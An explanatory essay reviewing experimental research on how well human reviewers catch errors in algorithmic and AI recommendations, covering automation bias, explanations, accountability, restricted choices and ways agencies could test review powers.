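In three public-sector experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and the same advice from a human expert. The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. None of the three groups was more inclined to follow the algorithm, which complicates the idea that people trust machines too much.

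The 904 participants did follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group of people, whether the advice came from a machine or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. The civil servants didn't show the same pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might have been different at another time.

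If officials defer to advice in general, replacing an algorithm's recommendation with a colleague's won't make them more critical. If they instead accept advice that fits their prejudices, they may correct the system's errors for some claimants and leave the same errors uncorrected for others.

People can also reject accurate outputs. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) recruited 493 people online and excluded 120, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest judged whether statements were truthful after seeing a model's verdict. They disagreed with the verdict more often when the model was confident that someone was lying. An official with the same reluctance to call people liars might correctly clear Ana but also clear a claimant who had hidden a pay rise.

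### Explanations, order and being watched

Explanations meant to help reviewers notice bad outputs can instead make their decisions worse. In 2021, Maia Jacobs and colleagues tested this with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for fictional patients. On average, recommendations didn't make the clinicians' choices more accurate, judged against a panel of experts. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians made significantly worse choices than they did with no recommendation. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable without giving the clinician any new facts to check it against.

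Later work has mostly confirmed that explanations don't reliably protect against error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education in the age of generative AI, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without it. Explaining a decision to the person it affects can still help correct errors, because Ana can respond with a fact that the official lacks.

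Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. This supports the Dutch regulator's suggestion that reviewers record their own judgement first. Doing so should help officials reject wrong scores, but it could also make them less willing to accept correct ones.

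Accountability can help or harm people's ability to catch errors, depending on what they have to answer for. In an experiment from 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Volunteers who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the aid's failures and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

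*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) varied whether an evaluator could see how much workers relied on an AI. The workers categorised images, then received a recommendation from the AI, which they knew was right 85 per cent of the time, and could change their answer. The evaluator's opinion affected whether they would get more work. Workers accepted fewer recommendations when the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they were likely to be. Their performance also got worse. Managers who praise officials for disagreeing with a system could likewise get more reversals and more mistakes.

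### A choice of one

Reviewers who can't change anything may also stop feeling responsible for the result. In the experiment *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty. For each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those offered. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe options, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last video, every option led to a crash.

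Participants with one option felt less responsible for the drone's crash than everyone else. Those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so even a narrow choice seemed to preserve a sense of responsibility. Participants with one option were also the only ones whose accuracy improved, because the AI had always left them a safe option in the first nine videos.

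Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The researchers think this was because rejection couldn't save the drone. That made rejection a pseudo-option, like a correction that an agency's software ignores.

This experiment measured feelings of responsibility, and people who feel responsible don't necessarily catch more errors. For nine of the ten videos, participants had no wrong advice to catch.

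### Conditions that help

Of the conditions that might help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, accountability for accuracy has the best evidence, though it comes from a simulated cockpit and not a benefits office. Forming a judgement before seeing the output probably helps too, because it reduces deference. Experience and independent information also seem to help, but researchers didn't assign them at random. The senior radiologists may have differed from their juniors in more than years of practice. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, but they already had the caller's account.

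Other influences can increase reversals without improving decisions. Workers rejected more good advice when an evaluator was watching, participants rejected confident accusations, and the European professionals overrode even strong recommendations almost half the time without choosing better applicants. Warning reviewers that a system may discriminate also seems to have little effect, since the professionals who received a warning followed their model as readily as the others did.

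These experiments provide little evidence on whether more time would help reviewers, though it plausibly would. Wilson and colleagues fixed the time at four minutes, and the drone's overseers all had seven seconds. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Doubling the time might help them, but so might telling them which 20 answers were most likely to have the wrong grade.

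### Powers the experiments leave out

Nearly all these experiments test only the power to reverse a decision. Participants see an output and accept or reject it. None could keep paying a benefit while they phoned an employer, refer a case to a colleague who was required to respond, report a faulty rule or compensate someone for losses. No experiment compared reviewers who were protected from penalties with reviewers who weren't.

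*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest to testing a pause. In one version, participants allow or deny every action that an AI agent proposes during a simulated day. In another, they decide beforehand which kinds of action need their permission. Both can delay an action until a person has looked at it, but the person has to decide using only what is on the screen. A pause would help Ana mainly by giving an official time to find information that isn't on the screen.

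Jabbour and colleagues tested deferral, in which the system passes a decision to a clinician. They also did not test escalation, in which an uncertain clinician passes the decision to a specialist. Escalation might raise the hit rate if the specialist knows more, or lower it if the clinician and specialist each assume the other has checked.

An agency could test these powers with ordinary staff and closed files. Suppose it gives 90 officials the same 40 claims, ten of which contain mistakes like the one in Ana's. Thirty officials can only confirm or reverse each decision, another thirty can also hold a claim for a day and request one document, and the rest can send it to a senior colleague. If the officials who can request documents catch eight of the ten mistakes and the others catch five, the agency learns that being able to hold a claim and request a document helped officials catch three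 more mistakes. It should also compare how often each group changes the 30 correct claims and how long claimants would have waited.

### What short tasks cannot show

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Such tasks let researchers know the right answer, but they remove much of what makes review difficult. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes on a survey for a $50 gift card. The researchers acknowledge that doctors might rely on an AI differently under the pressure of treating real patients.

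That difference could go either way. People may try harder when a real patient or claimant depends on them. But errors were far more common in the experiments than in most offices. Almost a third of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong. A 20-minute task can't reproduce the loss of vigilance that sets in when errors are rare, or show how a reviewer performs after two years with the same system.

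The bigger gap is that participants faced few consequences, losing a little money at most if they wrongly rejected a recommendation. Polish employment advisers and the official who handles Ana's objection had more to fear from a reversal, and no online panel can measure how much that fear lowers the hit rate. An agency could measure it by guaranteeing some randomly chosen teams that nobody will penalise them for an honest reversal, then comparing how many planted errors they and the other teams catch over the following year.
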